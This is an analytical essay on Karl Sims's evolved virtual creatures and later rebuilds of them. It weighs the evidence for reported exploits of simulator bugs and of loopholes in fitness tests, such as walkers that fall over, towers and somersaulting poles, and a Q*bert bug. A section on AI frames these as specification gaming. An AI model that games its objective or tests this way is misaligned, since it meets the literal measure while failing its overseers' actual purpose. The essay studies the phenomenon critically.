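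The post also shows that the story of a bug in self-collision was circulating within three and a half years of the papers, so Sims can't have first come up with it when he contributed to the later collection. But the accounts don't independently confirm each other. Only Sims, and perhaps a few colleagues at Thinking Machines, could have watched the faulty runs. Everyone else probably heard the story from him, directly or through others, so their accounts would tend to agree even if he misremembered it.

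Hayles writes that Sims gave his videotape to Nicholas Gessler, who let her watch it, and that she can no longer tell which of her essay's ideas started with Gessler. He also pointed out to her that one creature in the contest seems to check the positions of the cube and its opponent once, at the start, and then ignore them. She gives no source for her claim about paddles. Her next sentence quotes Sims's warning about bugs and cites a page of the SIGGRAPH paper, so a reader could easily assume that the paddles come from that page too, but they appear in neither paper. Hayles may have seen them on the tape or heard about them from Gessler.

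Several other details in her essay don't match the papers she cites:

- For the tall creatures that won the cube by falling on it, she cites a page on which Sims explains only how he discouraged the strategy.
- She mentions a limit on height, where the papers have only a limit on the number of parts.
- She quotes the word "interesting" as a sign that Sims stepped in to encourage certain kinds of evolution. On the page she cites, he used it to compare the results of different ways of pairing opponents.
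- In a long quotation about the limits of human design, she has "important" where Sims wrote "required".
- She lists the paper on the contest as an unpublished manuscript, but MIT Press published it in the conference proceedings in 1994, as the bibliographic record for Sims shows. Her page numbers match the printed ones.

These slips matter little to Hayles's argument, which is about the stories viewers tell themselves about the creatures, but they matter more to anyone using the essay as a technical record. The paddles could be real, but her account is too imprecise to establish that Sims had a second collision bug besides the one with the corners.

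Retellings can also merge exploits. In one online version, the walkers grow very tall and topple towards a target. The walking test had no target, so this version probably combines the falling walkers with the towers that fell onto the cube.

### The collection as evidence

Lehman and colleagues wanted to write down stories that researchers had passed on by word of mouth, a tradition they call "prone to error and outright loss". They sent a call to mailing lists on digital evolution, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes from the work of more than 50 researchers. Everyone behind a selected submission became a co-author. Lehman and colleagues describe the accounts as first-hand and the collection as fact-checked.

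The main reason to trust the reports of Sims's cases is that he is a coauthor of the paper by Lehman and colleagues. The passages about him are in the third person and quote no notes, program code or logs from the time. Lehman and colleagues argue that experimenters are well placed to report what surprised them. This is a good reason to believe that Sims was surprised, but a weaker reason to trust technical details such as the integration method or the kind of contact that triggered the collision bug. But a programmer who had to find and fix a fault is more likely than most people to remember what it was.

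The account of the walkers fits well with what Sims wrote in 1994. Both describe a trial of about ten seconds, a score for horizontal speed and a period before scoring in which the creature gives up its stored energy. The accounts of the swimmers and jumpers can't be compared with his papers in this way. It is also uncertain which task Sims tried first. Lehman and colleagues say that walking went wrong when he "initially" tried to evolve locomotion, and they introduce the swimmers as part of "further" experiments, but Sims didn't give the order in his 1994 papers.

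| Exploit | Earliest source found | Is Sims a source? | Reported change | Missing from the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmers twitch small parts | Lehman and colleagues, 2018 | Yes, as co-author | A patch, with no details | Number of runs, how often it evolved, step length, code |
| Creatures knock parts together | Witham, 1997; corners and jumping only in Lehman and colleagues, 2018 | Yes, for the corners | A patch, with no details | Number of runs, how often it evolved, heights reached, code |
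| Creatures hit themselves with paddles | Hayles, 1999 | Not directly | None | Task, origin of the report, whether this is the same bug |
| Walkers fall over | SIGGRAPH paper, 1994, as a risk; Lehman and colleagues, 2018, as an event | Yes, for both | Settling phase | Number of runs, how often it evolved, heights and speeds |
| Tall creatures fall onto the cube | Artificial Life paper, 1994, as a risk; Hayles, 1999, as an event | Yes, for the risk | Settling and the slanted plane | Whether tall creatures did it, how often, angle of the plane |

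### Does evolution inevitably find the bugs?

Sims's warning about simulation bugs has become the best-known sentence of the SIGGRAPH paper, but a shortened version makes a broader claim than he did. W. Langdon's online bibliography of genetic programming quotes Sims as writing that "Any [simulation] bugs" will inevitably be exploited. The full sentence covers only round-off errors and bugs that leak energy. The difference matters because creatures cannot exploit a bug that slows them all down.

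Even in its full form, the claim is stronger than the mathematics of the search. Let $p$ be the chance that a newly tested creature happens to trigger a useful fault, and let $n$ be the number of creatures tested. If the tests were independent, the chance that at least one creature triggers the fault would be

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

A run of 100 generations tests about 24,000 creatures. If one creature in 10,000 triggers a given fault, a single run has a 91% chance of finding it. If only one in a million does, the chance falls to 2.4% per run, and Sims would have needed about 100 runs to reach 91%.

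The tests are not really independent, since most creatures are altered copies of earlier ones. A population of close relatives tries fewer kinds of body than the same number of random creatures would, so it may never come near the fault. But if a small move towards the fault already raises the score, selection can lead the population there step by step, making a discovery much more likely than the formula suggests.

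Once a creature finds a useful fault, selection spreads the exploit quickly. Suppose one of the 60 survivors has an exploit and scores twice as much as each of the others, and half of its offspring inherit the exploit. It can expect about eight offspring, so the next generation has about five creatures with the exploit, including the parent. The same calculation gives about 23 in the generation after that and 90 in the next, more than enough to fill all 60 survivor places. One creature's exploit could take over a population in three rounds of breeding, out of the 50 to 100 in one of Sims's runs.

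"Inevitably" is therefore fair as advice to programmers, who should expect the search to find a useful bug if it runs long enough. It is harder to support as a factual claim, even with more experience, because a bug that no creature exploited could have gone unnoticed. According to Witham, Sims learned of the momentum bug because the creatures exploited it. If he found other bugs the same way, most of the bugs he knew about would have been exploited ones, even if evolution had missed many others.

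The known cases can't show how often exploits occurred, because Sims never reported how many runs he made. The published accounts are compatible with three exploits in 10 runs, which would be a constant nuisance, or three in 1,000, which would be a curiosity. The rate would also change over time, because a fault can turn up in run after run until someone repairs it.

The selection of anecdotes makes the collection even less useful for estimating frequency. Lehman and colleagues asked for surprises, so a researcher whose creatures had simply learned to swim had nothing to submit, and they then chose the best stories from the 90 submissions. They write that the variety of anecdotes shows how "common and widespread" such results are. The cases come from many different systems and research groups, which shows that the results are widespread, but showing that they are common would require counting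 the runs in which nothing odd happened.

### Evolution as a debugger

Sims found evolution an amusing way to debug a simulator, but "not necessarily the most practical" one. He didn't explain why, though his system suggests some reasons. A run took about three hours and tended to reveal only the fault that increased fitness most, so a programmer would have to fix that fault and run the evolution again to find the next. A successful creature also doesn't show where the mistake is in the code. For the momentum bug, a direct check would have been faster. The program could add up the momentum of all the parts before and after every collision between them and stop whenever the total changed.

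Lehman and colleagues view such exploits more favourably, writing that they "can enable efficient debugging". Their best support comes from outside Sims's work. After Robert Feldt's simulated aircraft brakes exploited a number overflow, the experience led to proposals to use evolution deliberately to test software. Researchers later recognised this as important early work in search-based software engineering, which applies such search methods to programming problems. Evolution can be useful in testing because it tries combinations that no tester would think of. Sims's objection still applies to faults that an ordinary check would catch.

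### From artificial life to AI

In AI research, specification gaming means meeting an objective as literally stated without achieving its purpose. Lehman and colleagues describe the same problem under the heading "misspecified fitness functions", and open that part of the collection with Sims's falling walkers. They compare the problem to a genie that grants a wish in an unwanted way, and to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people are under pressure to maximise it.

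The collection also includes examples closer to current AI than the block creatures. In one, an evolutionary algorithm exploited a bug in the Atari game *Q\*bert*. Atari games are a common benchmark for deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to maximise a score.

Lehman and colleagues put the twitching swimmers and the corner jumpers under a separate heading, "unintended debugging". A list that counts all of Sims's cases as specification gaming does not distinguish simulator faults from test loopholes. The falling walkers are a better example of specification gaming. They are also better documented, because Sims published the remedy in 1994 and later co-authored a description of the behaviour.

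## Rebuilt walkers and swimmers

Another way to check the story of the exploits is to rebuild Sims's system and see whether similar gaits and exploits evolve. The results are weaker evidence the more a rebuild differs from the original, and none of the rebuilds is a close copy.

Loopholes in the test should reappear wherever someone rewards distance travelled, but a simulator fault is specific to one program's code. A rebuild that uses different code won't inherit that fault, though it may have others.

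### What a rebuild had to guess

Sims's papers give the population size, the mating probabilities and the list of neuron functions. They omit the viscosity of the water, the extra weight given to the final phase of a swim, the depth at which an overlap counted as too deep, and the rule for deciding when a creature had settled. Miconi and Channon wrote in *A virtual creatures model for studies in artificial evolution* (2005) that missing information on crucial aspects had been an obstacle to replication. They didn't list the gaps, but they released their own program under a free licence and printed a table of its constants.

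The physics was probably a bigger obstacle than the missing constants. Ray reports in *Aesthetically Evolved Virtual Pets* (2000) that Sims said the physics simulation was the hardest part of the code to write and took more than 95% of the computing time. Sims advised him to use a ready-made library. Chaumont, Egli and Adami observed in *Evolution of Virtual Catapults* (2006) that such software takes so much work that projects rarely last long enough to answer a question about evolution.

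By 1999 games programmers could buy physics engines as libraries to plug into their own code, and an ordinary PC could run one fast enough to evolve creatures. Taylor and Massey built their version of Sims's creatures in 1999 and early 2000 while working for MathEngine, which sold one of these engines. A run of 300 creatures over 50 to 100 generations took four to eight hours on a single PC, whereas Sims had needed about three hours on 32 processors. Their interest was partly commercial. In *Artificial Life Techniques for Generating Controllers for Physically Modelled Characters* (2000), Taylor imagined a "virtual zoo" of evolved creatures that games companies could license.

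### Joints that can come apart

Sims's program and MathEngine hold a body together in different ways. Featherstone's method, which Sims used, stores the position of the root part and the angles of the joints. Any set of such numbers describes a connected body, so a joint can't come apart. MathEngine stores the position and orientation of every part separately and treats each joint as a set of conditions the parts must meet. A body of ten parts has 60 coordinates. If the parts are connected by nine ball-and-socket joints, which impose three conditions each, the 27 conditions leave 33 independent ways to move. At every step the engine has to find forces that satisfy all 27.

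It never satisfies them exactly. If $C$ is the gap at a joint, numerical errors make $C$ drift away from zero. MathEngine used a correction called Baumgarte stabilisation, which in its standard form chooses the forces so that

$$\ddot{C} = -2\alpha\,\dot{C} - \beta^2 C$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. The gap then closes like a damped spring, as long as the errors stay small. Taylor and Massey argued that Sims's method is fast but that theirs can potentially cope with harder cases, such as many contacts at once or bodies with closed loops of parts. They described Sims's contacts as penalty springs, which is half the story, since he used impulses for fast collisions.

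They also replaced the rectangular blocks with capsules (cylinders with rounded ends), because collisions between capsules take much less computation to detect. Two capsules overlap when the distance between their central axes is smaller than the sum of their radii, and the shortest line between the axes gives the direction in which to push them apart. Capsules have no corners, so if Sims's jumpers did exploit an ambiguous push between two corners, this rebuild couldn't have reproduced that fault.

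The water was different too. In Sims's world, drag grew in proportion to speed, but Taylor and Massey made it grow with the square of the speed at right angles to a part's long axis. A limb that moves broadside over a distance $d$ at speed $v$ takes a time $d/v$, so the total push it receives is

$$c\,A\,v^2 \cdot \frac{d}{v} = c\,A\,v\,d$$

where $A$ is the area it presents. In Sims's water the push over a given distance didn't depend on speed, so a fast stroke and a slow return along the same path cancelled out. Here a stroke at 4 units per second gets four times the push of a return at 1 unit per second. A creature could swim just by beating a limb fast one way and slowly back.

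The effectors followed a new rule as well. Sims's applied a force or torque directly. Taylor and Massey's controllers named a desired orientation for each ball-and-socket joint, and a proportional-derivative actuator turned the joint towards it. Such an actuator typically applies a torque of

$$\tau = k_p(\theta_{\text{target}} - \theta) - k_d\,\dot{\theta}$$

which pulls harder the further the joint is from its target and brakes it as it moves. In early experiments, useful movements evolved much faster with these actuators.

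Taylor and Massey called their changes "more technical than scientific". That seems fair when asking whether evolution can find ways to move, but the technical details determine which exploits exist.

### Walking without oscillators

Miconi and Channon objected to Sims's wave-producing neurons, which they considered a large amount of built-in knowledge about how to move. They instead used ordinary summing neurons with a fixed S-shaped output curve. A single neuron of this kind can't generate a rhythm, so any rhythm had to come from several components acting together.

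They also simplified the bodies. Every joint was a hinge, and the genotype allowed mirrored limbs but no loops, so one node couldn't produce a chain of repeated segments. The controller set a target speed for each hinge, and a motor drove the hinge toward that speed without exceeding a fixed maximum torque.

To find out how the evolved controllers worked, Miconi and Channon disabled neurons one at a time and watched what changed. In one crawler, each arm had an upper part hinged to the trunk and a lower part hinged to the upper one. Let $\theta_1$ be the angle of the upper joint and $\theta_2$ that of the lower. The angle of each joint controlled the speed of the other, with opposite signs. For small movements, and leaving out constant terms, their description amounts to

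$$\dot{\theta}_1 = -a\,\theta_2, \qquad \dot{\theta}_2 = b\,\theta_1$$

with $a$ and $b$ positive. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

$$\ddot{\theta}_1 = -ab\,\theta_1$$

which is the equation of a swing with angular frequency $\sqrt{ab}$. Two crossed connections therefore make an oscillator. The upper joint raised and lowered the arm while the lower one swung the "foot" back and forth. The foot moved backwards fastest when the arm was lowest and forwards fastest when the arm was highest, so the creature stepped.

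The signal in this circuit sets a motor's speed, so the angle of a joint is the accumulated total of the signals it has received. Sims's integrating neuron computed the same kind of total. Miconi and Channon removed that neuron from the controller but in effect built one into every hinge. Their creatures still had to evolve their rhythm, though from more helpful components than the phrase "standard neurons" suggests.

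Their system also dropped Sims's rule of scale. Every motor had the same maximum strength, and the mass of a part was

$$m = 0.8\,\tanh(xyz)$$

where $x$, $y$ and $z$ are its dimensions. A part with a volume of 1 has a mass of 0.61, and one with a volume of 10 has a mass of 0.8, as does one with a volume of 100. Sims's creatures paid for growth because their weight outran their strength. Here a large part got bigger at almost no cost in weight, although a long limb was still harder to turn.

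Miconi and Channon found a limitation in Sims's design that he hadn't discussed. When a limb is mirrored, both copies inherit the same connections, so the parent part sends the same signals to both and can't distinguish the signals coming back from each. This means a trunk can't steer by signaling the left leg to push harder than the right. Miconi and Channon kept the limitation because their creatures only had to move in one direction.

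### Which gaits came back

Snakes were common among Taylor and Massey's swimmers, as they had been in several of Sims's runs. Other swimmers pushed against the water with appendages, and some spiralled forwards like a corkscrew, a movement that Sims's papers don't mention. The drag rule may have helped the snakes, because a capsule that slides along its own axis meets no resistance. On land, some creatures crawled with the whole body and others pushed with appendages.

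How often each type evolved is less clear. Taylor and Massey looked at runs after a few generations and continued only those that seemed interesting or unusual. They also raised the odds that a new controller component would be an oscillator. Both choices helped them collect a variety of creatures, but the proportions don't measure how often each type would evolve without this intervention.

Miconi and Channon reported the outcomes of all 15 runs in a set. Thirteen evolved efficient locomotion, one produced no interesting behaviour, and one started late and was still performing poorly at the end. In most of the successful runs, the best score stayed low while the creatures moved only until their joints reached their limits, rose quickly once something began to oscillate, and levelled off when the population had refined one kind of body. The runs levelled off at different scores because they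 had settled on different gaits. "Crawlers" pulled themselves along on two symmetrical limbs, "snakes" undulated, and "bouncers" used rapid oscillations to jump forwards. The snakes evolved without the repeated segments that made snakes easy to describe in Sims's code.

This success rate took a lot of computing. Each run tested 500,000 offspring for 100 simulated seconds each, or about 579 days of simulated time. That is roughly 200 times the 67 or so simulated hours in one of Sims's 100-generation runs. The result is not evidence of how often Sims's own runs succeeded. *Creature Evolver*, the amateur system mentioned earlier, also rewarded distance travelled, and its programmer wrote that most runs did not produce very interesting movement.

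Miconi and Channon claimed that, to their knowledge, theirs was the first replication to match Sims's results in efficiency and complexity while using standard neurons and realistic Newtonian physics. Those two conditions narrow the claim considerably. The neuron condition alone excludes Taylor and Massey's earlier work, which used Sims's kind of neuron, however well their creatures moved. Miconi later claimed that the larger system in his thesis, which also included the contest for the cube, was the first complete reimplementation.

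They judged Taylor and Massey's earlier rebuild "by visual inspection" and wrote that its results "do not compare favourably to Sims' (or to ours)". They admitted that this was partly subjective and proposed a more objective criterion, which compares the speed of a creature's limbs with the speed of the whole creature. If the limbs move much faster than the body, most of the activity is wasted jittering. But they published no such figures for their own creatures, Sims's or Taylor and Massey's, so the comparison still depends on watching videos.

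Taylor and Massey's paper gives some reasons for caution about this judgement. They had spent less time on crawlers than on swimmers, while Miconi and Channon evolved only land creatures, so few of the creatures can be compared directly. Taylor and Massey also picked creatures for variety as well as performance, and their runs were far shorter, with about as many tests as Sims's. They did concede that populations often got stuck on poor solutions, and the judgement may well be right about the creatures they showed. But it doesn't establish that their design was worse, because Miconi and Channon tested about 20 times as many creatures per run.

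Chaumont and colleagues stayed closer to Sims's design. They used rectangular blocks and the same kind of graph genotype, but with fewer types of neuron, as Chaumont and Adami (2011) later noted in *Evolution of Sustained Foraging in 3D Environments With Physics*. Their program could switch between physics engines. For the experiments they used the free Open Dynamics Engine, which doesn't simulate fluids, so they evolved no swimmers. They allowed only hinges, for stability.

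To check the system, they repeated the walking experiment, selecting for forward progress on the ground. They reported many of Sims's strategies and a few additional ones. Their creatures walked on two legs or four, or moved like caterpillars, snakes and lizards. They also mention "rolling" and "pushing", awkward gaits that seemed to be passing stages. In the 2006 paper, they don't identify which of these strategies were new. Rolling, at least, had a precedent, since the narration of Sims's video, as transcribed by Complexity Explorer, describes a creature that tumbled because of a mutation. According to Chaumont and Adami, forward locomotion emerged reliably within 20 generations.

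Crawling, undulating and pushing with limbs reappeared in rebuilds with different physics engines, joints and controllers. This is fairly good evidence that these ways of moving suit jointed bodies in general and didn't depend on a quirk of Sims's program. The evidence is weaker for water than for land, because it rests mainly on one rebuild with a different drag law.

Steering was much harder to reproduce. Ray used a genetic algorithm to evolve creatures that followed a moving object. He kept about a dozen of them but didn't report a success rate. Chaumont and Adami reported one for a 2011 version of their system, which had all of Sims's neuron types. They placed food 10 metres away in different directions. After 40 generations, only 3% of 400 runs had produced a creature that took at least two different paths for different food positions.

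They scored each creature by the geometric mean of its trials, where Sims had used the ordinary average. The fast creature in the earlier example, which went round in circles when the light was behind it, would score

$$\sqrt[4]{1.5 \times 1.5 \times 1.5 \times 0} = 0$$

and lose to the steadier one that it beat under Sims's rule. Even with this stricter score, Chaumont and Adami had to choose the most promising creature by eye, start a new set of runs with copies of it, and repeat this five times. Their best creatures then reached several food sources in a row more than 90% of the time on average. Since Sims didn't say how many runs lay behind his light followers, these are the clearest figures on how rare steering can be, though in another system and after fewer generations.

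### From walking to throwing

Chaumont and colleagues then evolved catapults, creatures that threw one of their own blocks as far as possible. They described the changes this required to the fitness function and the parts as minor. Each creature had a throwing arm with a detachable projectile at its end. Four neurons guaranteed that the arm eventually let go, but the rest of the controller could trigger the release earlier. The score was the distance between the projectile and the centre of gravity of the rest of the body.

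Over 17 runs, the throwing distance rose at a roughly steady rate and then levelled off. Some creatures pushed the block away. Others hit it with a flat part like a baseball bat, or dropped it and kicked it as it touched the ground. One, called the acrobat, started upright on its own projectile, turned a somersault and let go at the top. In another experiment, creatures without a target sensor evolved to throw towards a fixed point. Their aim was built into the body and controller, and the blocks came to rest far from the point because the score still rewarded distance.

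The projectiles also evolved, from cubes into flat square slabs. Well-thrown slabs rolled a long way after landing, and the test counted the roll. The experimenters treated this as a successful adaptation because they wanted to see diverse throwing strategies. It would have been a loophole in the test if they had wanted long flights.

### Loopholes in the distance tests

Taylor and Massey had more trouble with their scoring. When they scored swimmers by how far their centre of mass moved, many populations settled on "one push" creatures, which thrust once and drifted to a halt. Giving more weight to the final part of the trial, as Sims had, helped somewhat, but populations still got stuck fairly often. In the first generations hardly any creature repeats a stroke, so one that is still drifting at the end beats one that never moved. Taylor and Massey mostly chose parents by picking two creatures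 and usually taking the fitter, which rewards even a tiny lead. Once one-push creatures had taken over, no easy series of mutations led from one push to many.

Taylor and Massey suspected that a longer trial would have helped in some cases. Miconi and Channon's results are consistent with this. Their trials lasted 100 seconds, compared with 10 to 50 for Taylor and Massey. Their populations also began with creatures that moved briefly and stopped, but most populations got past that stage. However, Miconi and Channon changed too many other things to attribute this to the longer trials.

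The creatures described earlier that started folded up and then unfolded exploited the same measure. Taylor and Massey tried scoring a creature by the part that had moved least, so that stretching away from an anchored part would gain it nothing. They concluded that careful rules could presumably exclude every unwanted behaviour, but this defeated part of the purpose, since they had hoped to state a goal in general terms and let evolution find a way to meet it.

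None of the papers on these rebuilds describes a population of tall creatures that fell over. Miconi and Channon guarded against them from the start by not scoring the first eighth of each trial, or 12.5 seconds. By the formula used earlier for a falling pole, a pole leaning one degree at the start would hit the ground in that time unless it was taller than about 84 metres. Their method is simpler than Sims's settling phase, but it leaves the motors on, so a creature could in principle hold itself up and fall later. Like Sims in 1994, they mentioned falling as something to prevent but did not say they had seen it.

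The falling exploit did turn up in a project that wasn't a rebuild. *Genetic Robots* (2006), an amateur programmer's account of work that began around 1999, describes flat robots made of masses and springs, inspired by the online game Soda Constructor. When the programmer rewarded robots for crossing a room, a tall stick evolved that fell over. When the programmer instead rewarded them for touching one wall and then the other, a very wide robot evolved that collapsed onto both. After the programmer removed the walls, a pogo stick evolved.

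The pogo stick depended on a simulator bug. The program had left mass out of the force of gravity, so gravity pulled equally on every mass and heavier ones accelerated less. The pogo stick had evolved a heavy top end, which fell slowly as a result. Once the bug was fixed, simple pogo sticks no longer worked. A walking robot evolved only after the programmer began to ignore the early part of each trial, up to half of the distance travelled in later generations. Unlike Sims's towers, the pogo stick was two-dimensional and had no blocks or neurons. This supports the view that the loophole comes from rewarding distance rather than from anything particular to his creatures.

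### Faults in the new engines

No account of rebuilt walkers or swimmers describes exactly the faults that Sims is said to have patched, but the programs that used MathEngine had another serious fault. Some of Taylor and Massey's creatures evolved movements too violent for the engine to resolve. The solver then failed to find forces that held the joints together, and the integrator computed false velocities, so the parts flew off in random directions, which Taylor and Massey called exploding. Their program counted the engine's warnings and stopped the trial of any creature that caused too many or had visibly exploded. Taylor and Massey were working for the company that made the engine, which makes their account of its faults somewhat more credible.

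It is unclear whether this counts as an exploit. Selection for distance favours vigorous movement, which could push creatures to the limit of what the engine can handle even if they gained nothing from the errors. Taylor and Massey don't report that exploding creatures earned high scores, but their trial checks would have removed most of the evidence.

Ray used the same version of MathEngine, but he had no score for most of his creatures and bred the ones he liked. One early form, six flat panels with a row of bars on either side, hardly moved, so he selected for motion. When a descendant exploded, he noticed that an explosion is also motion and chose that creature as a parent. He then bred for a longer delay before the explosion until it stopped happening. The result, Ladder13, scattered its parts in a whirl and then pulled them back into place. Ladder13 used a simulator fault, but it wasn't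 an exploit, because Ray had seen the fault and wanted the effect.

Ray's swimmers were more like Sims's. Ray found that some accumulated unnatural amounts of linear or angular momentum, and the cause he gave was the way the program computed drag. He usually ran it with collision detection off, because neither of his two detection methods worked well, so several boxes could occupy the same space. The program computed drag on all their surfaces, including hidden ones, so five boxes in one place pushed against the water with five times the force of one. Sims had applied drag only to exposed surfaces. Like Sims's creatures, Ray's gained speed from an error in the physics, but the error was different and Ray wasn't selecting for speed. He left the error in because he wanted striking movement rather than accurate physics.

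Miconi and Channon report no physics faults, and their settings may have helped prevent them. Their motors could aim for at most 4 radians per second. At that speed, a joint turns 2.3 degrees in each of their 0.01-second steps, compared with 11.5 degrees in the 0.05-second steps that Taylor and Massey usually used. Their settings also include ERP and CFM, which are names from the Open Dynamics Engine, where ERP is the share of a joint's error that the program tries to correct at each step. If their ERP worked the same way, its value of 0.015 means that an error would take about 46 steps to halve. Such gentle corrections are less likely to throw parts around.

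Miconi and Channon don't describe any check on momentum or energy. Their most efficient creatures were "constantly jumping", and in that gait it would be hard to see whether the simulator was wrongly adding a small push at each contact. The lack of a reported check is weaker evidence of such an error than a reported fault would be, and the same is true for Chaumont and colleagues' walkers.

| System | Engine | Controller and joints | Task | Gaits | Exploits or faults reported |
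|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and Massey | MathEngine | Sims's types of neuron; ball-and-socket joints driven to a target angle | Swimming, crawling | Snakes, paddlers, corkscrews; whole-body and limbed crawlers | One push, unfolding; bodies that exploded |
| Miconi and Channon | Not named | Standard neurons; hinges driven to a target speed | Walking | Crawlers, snakes, bouncers | None; start of trial unscored to prevent falling |
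| Chaumont and colleagues | Open Dynamics Engine | Fewer neuron types than Sims; hinges | Walking, throwing | Two-legged, four-legged, caterpillar, snake, lizard, rolling, pushing | None |
| Ray | MathEngine | Many computing elements; joints driven to set angles | Human choice; following an object | Swimming, crawling, writhing | Unnatural momentum, multiplied drag, explosions, some bred on purpose |
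| *Genetic Robots* | Programmer's own, in two dimensions | Springs that contract in rhythm | Crossing a room, distance | Pogo stick, leaning triangle, walker | Falling stick, collapse onto both walls, gravity bug |

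## Rebuilt jumpers, fighters and multi-skilled creatures

Peter Krčah, of Charles University in Prague, bred jumping creatures on a different simulation platform from Sims's. Lehman and colleagues, who include Krčah, describe two versions of his test, and creatures found a way to satisfy each without jumping.

In the first version, fitness was the greatest height a creature's centre of gravity reached during the trial. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground. It occasionally produced a tall tower that stood still.

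The tower scored because the test measured height above the ground rather than height gained. A uniform creature 15 cm tall has its centre at 7.5 cm, and a 7 cm jump raises it to 14.5 cm. A uniform tower of height $H$ has its centre at $H/2$ without moving, so a 29 cm tower matches the jumper and any taller one beats it. Subtracting the starting height would have reduced the tower's score to zero, but a creature could then have scored by starting folded up and standing.

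Krčah instead defined fitness as the greatest height reached by the block that was closest to the ground at the start. A motionless tower now scored nothing, because its bottom block stayed where it was.

The new scores surprised him. Some extremely tall creatures seemed to jump nearly ten times as well as before. When he watched them, he saw a long thin pole with a few large blocks on top, like a head. The creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground, fell head first and somersaulted, so that the foot, which was the block the program was tracking, swung high into the air.

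This takes no energy beyond what the starting position supplies. Suppose the head weighs 0.9 kg, and the pole weighs 0.1 kg and is 70 cm long. The head releases 6.2 joules as it falls to the ground, and raising the pole from flat to upright takes only 0.34 joules. The creature's centre of gravity ends far lower than it began, but the tracked block has risen 70 cm. If the real jumpers still managed about 7 cm, the 70 cm rise would be a tenfold improvement.

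Sims's measure is the height of whichever part is lowest at each moment, so it is zero whenever the head touches the ground. The table compares the three measures, ignoring the thickness of the blocks.

| Creature | Highest centre of gravity | Highest point of the block that began lowest | Greatest height of the lowest part at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 cm creature that jumps 7 cm | 14.5 cm | 7 cm | 7 cm |
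| 70 cm uniform tower that stands still | 35 cm | 0 | 0 |
| 70 cm pole with a heavy head that turns upside down | 67 cm | 70 cm | 0, if some part always touches the ground |

Height could still help a moving creature under Sims's measure. A uniform, upright 70 cm pole that kicks itself into a spin of 10 radians per second, without pushing itself upwards, is horizontal after 0.16 seconds. Its centre has dropped 12 cm by then, but the whole pole is 23 cm off the ground, three times as high as the 7 cm jumper. Sims reported no such creature, and a settling phase would lay a thin pole flat before it could spin.

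A settling phase would have helped Krčah's second test less. A creature lying on the ground could still score by rearing up on one end if the block at the other end had started lowest. This loophole exists because the test relies on one block chosen in advance, which Sims's measure does not.

Krčah was mainly interested in a better search method. His thesis, *Evolutionary development of robotic organisms* (2013), presents Hierarchical NEAT, which extends an algorithm for evolving neural networks to whole creatures. It starts from minimal bodies and adds to them gradually. It also sorts creatures into species, which protects new designs from direct competition with established ones, and matches corresponding structures when two creatures mate. The thesis reports significantly better performance on every task tested. However, a more effective search can also be more effective at finding loopholes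 in a test.

Krčah's thesis also reports two supporting experiments on features of Sims's controllers. At least in his system, creatures could evolve to follow a light without a central group of neurons like Sims's to coordinate them, and the choice of neuron functions made no significant difference to evolution.

### Creatures that trade blows

Sims's contestants could shove or pin each other, but not injure each other. Miconi and Channon had used the cube in their own rebuild, but Miconi's *In Silicon No One Can Hear You Scream* (2008) replaced it with physical combat. Miconi wrote that, to his knowledge, this was the first realistic combat between virtual creatures, based on actual contact and damage. Earlier systems had included fights, but only in highly abstract forms.

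Colliding limbs receive equal and opposite impulses, so a test that measured damage by impulse alone would assign as much damage to the attacker as to the victim. Miconi divided the damage in proportion to how much each limb had contributed to causing the collision and to its depth.

A simple rule of this kind would compare how fast each limb moves towards the other. Suppose one creature's arm moves at 3 metres per second towards an opponent's leg, and the leg moves towards the arm at 1 metre per second. In a step of 1/100 second they can sink up to 4 cm into each other, and the arm accounts for 3 cm of that. If the collision is worth 8 points of damage, the arm's owner inflicts 6 and the leg's owner inflicts 2. If the leg had been still, the arm's owner would have inflicted all 8.

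Depth is a slightly odd quantity to reward, because real rigid blocks never overlap. In a simulation, it depends on the arm's speed and on when contact begins within an integration step. At the same speed, an arm that hits just after the step starts sinks in much further before the program first checks than one that hits near the end. A score based on that first check would depend partly on luck, but averaged over many blows it would still favour fast limbs.

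Miconi described and illustrated the wide range of bodies and fighting styles that evolved. In Sims's contest, the cube gave both creatures a reason to go to the same place. In a fight scored only by damage, two creatures that never met would tie, however well they could fight.

Lessin, Fussell and Miikkulainen (2013), in *Open-Ended Behavioral Complexity for Evolved Virtual Creatures*, credited Miconi with the first real combat between evolved creatures but doubted that it required new behaviour. In their view, his fighters essentially followed a target and collided with it, and the program counted the collisions as damage. As in the example above, an arm held rigidly in front of a charging body contributes as much to a collision as one that swings at the same speed. Their objection is only about how many skills a creature needs, so a fight could still reward different bodies from those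 that win a race to a light.

Miconi made his source code public, so other researchers can check its collisions for missing momentum, which they can't do with Sims's faulty code.

### Ten skills in one creature

Lessin and colleagues define behavioural complexity as the number of distinguishable behaviours a creature can perform. By their count, most of Sims's creatures had one, such as swimming or jumping, and his light followers had perhaps four. They wrote that other researchers had matched this level several times since 1994 but had never clearly exceeded it.

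Their basic system resembles Sims's, with a graph for the body and a network of simple functions for the controller. It runs on NVIDIA's PhysX, a physics engine widely used in games, and its parts can be boxes, spheres or capsules. Simulated muscles replace direct forces at the joints. Each muscle is a spring attached to two neighbouring parts, and the controller changes its stiffness. If a muscle has a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre while it shortens by 10 cm and 50 while it lengthens again, it adds

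$$\tfrac{1}{2}(200 - 50) \times 0.1^2 = 0.75 \text{ J}$$

to the creature's motion in each cycle.

Instead of one test for the whole repertoire, a creature went through a *syllabus*, a sequence of ten tasks that the researchers had designed.

| Skill | Earlier skills it uses | What the test rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Move forward | None | Speed, then efficiency |
| 2. Turn left | None | Turning while staying roughly in place |
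| 3. Turn right | None | The same, in the other direction |
| 4. Turn to a light | 2, 3 | Facing the light, averaged over four positions |
| 5. Move to a light | 1, 4 | Reaching the light, averaged over five positions |
| 6. Strike | None | A blow to the ground underneath |
| 7. Attack | 5, 6 | Being close to the target at the first strong blow |
| 8. Turn from a light | 2, 3 | Facing away, tested in thirteen directions |
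| 9. Retreat | 1, 8 | Average distance from the light |
| 10. Fight or flight | 7, 9 | Attacking a harmless target and fleeing a dangerous one |

The test for moving forward combined two aims in one number. If $s$ is the creature's speed, $s_{\max}$ the maximum speed, $d$ the width of a speed band and $e$ its efficiency between 0 and 1, its fitness was

$$\frac{d\left(\lfloor s/d \rfloor + e\right)}{s_{\max}}$$

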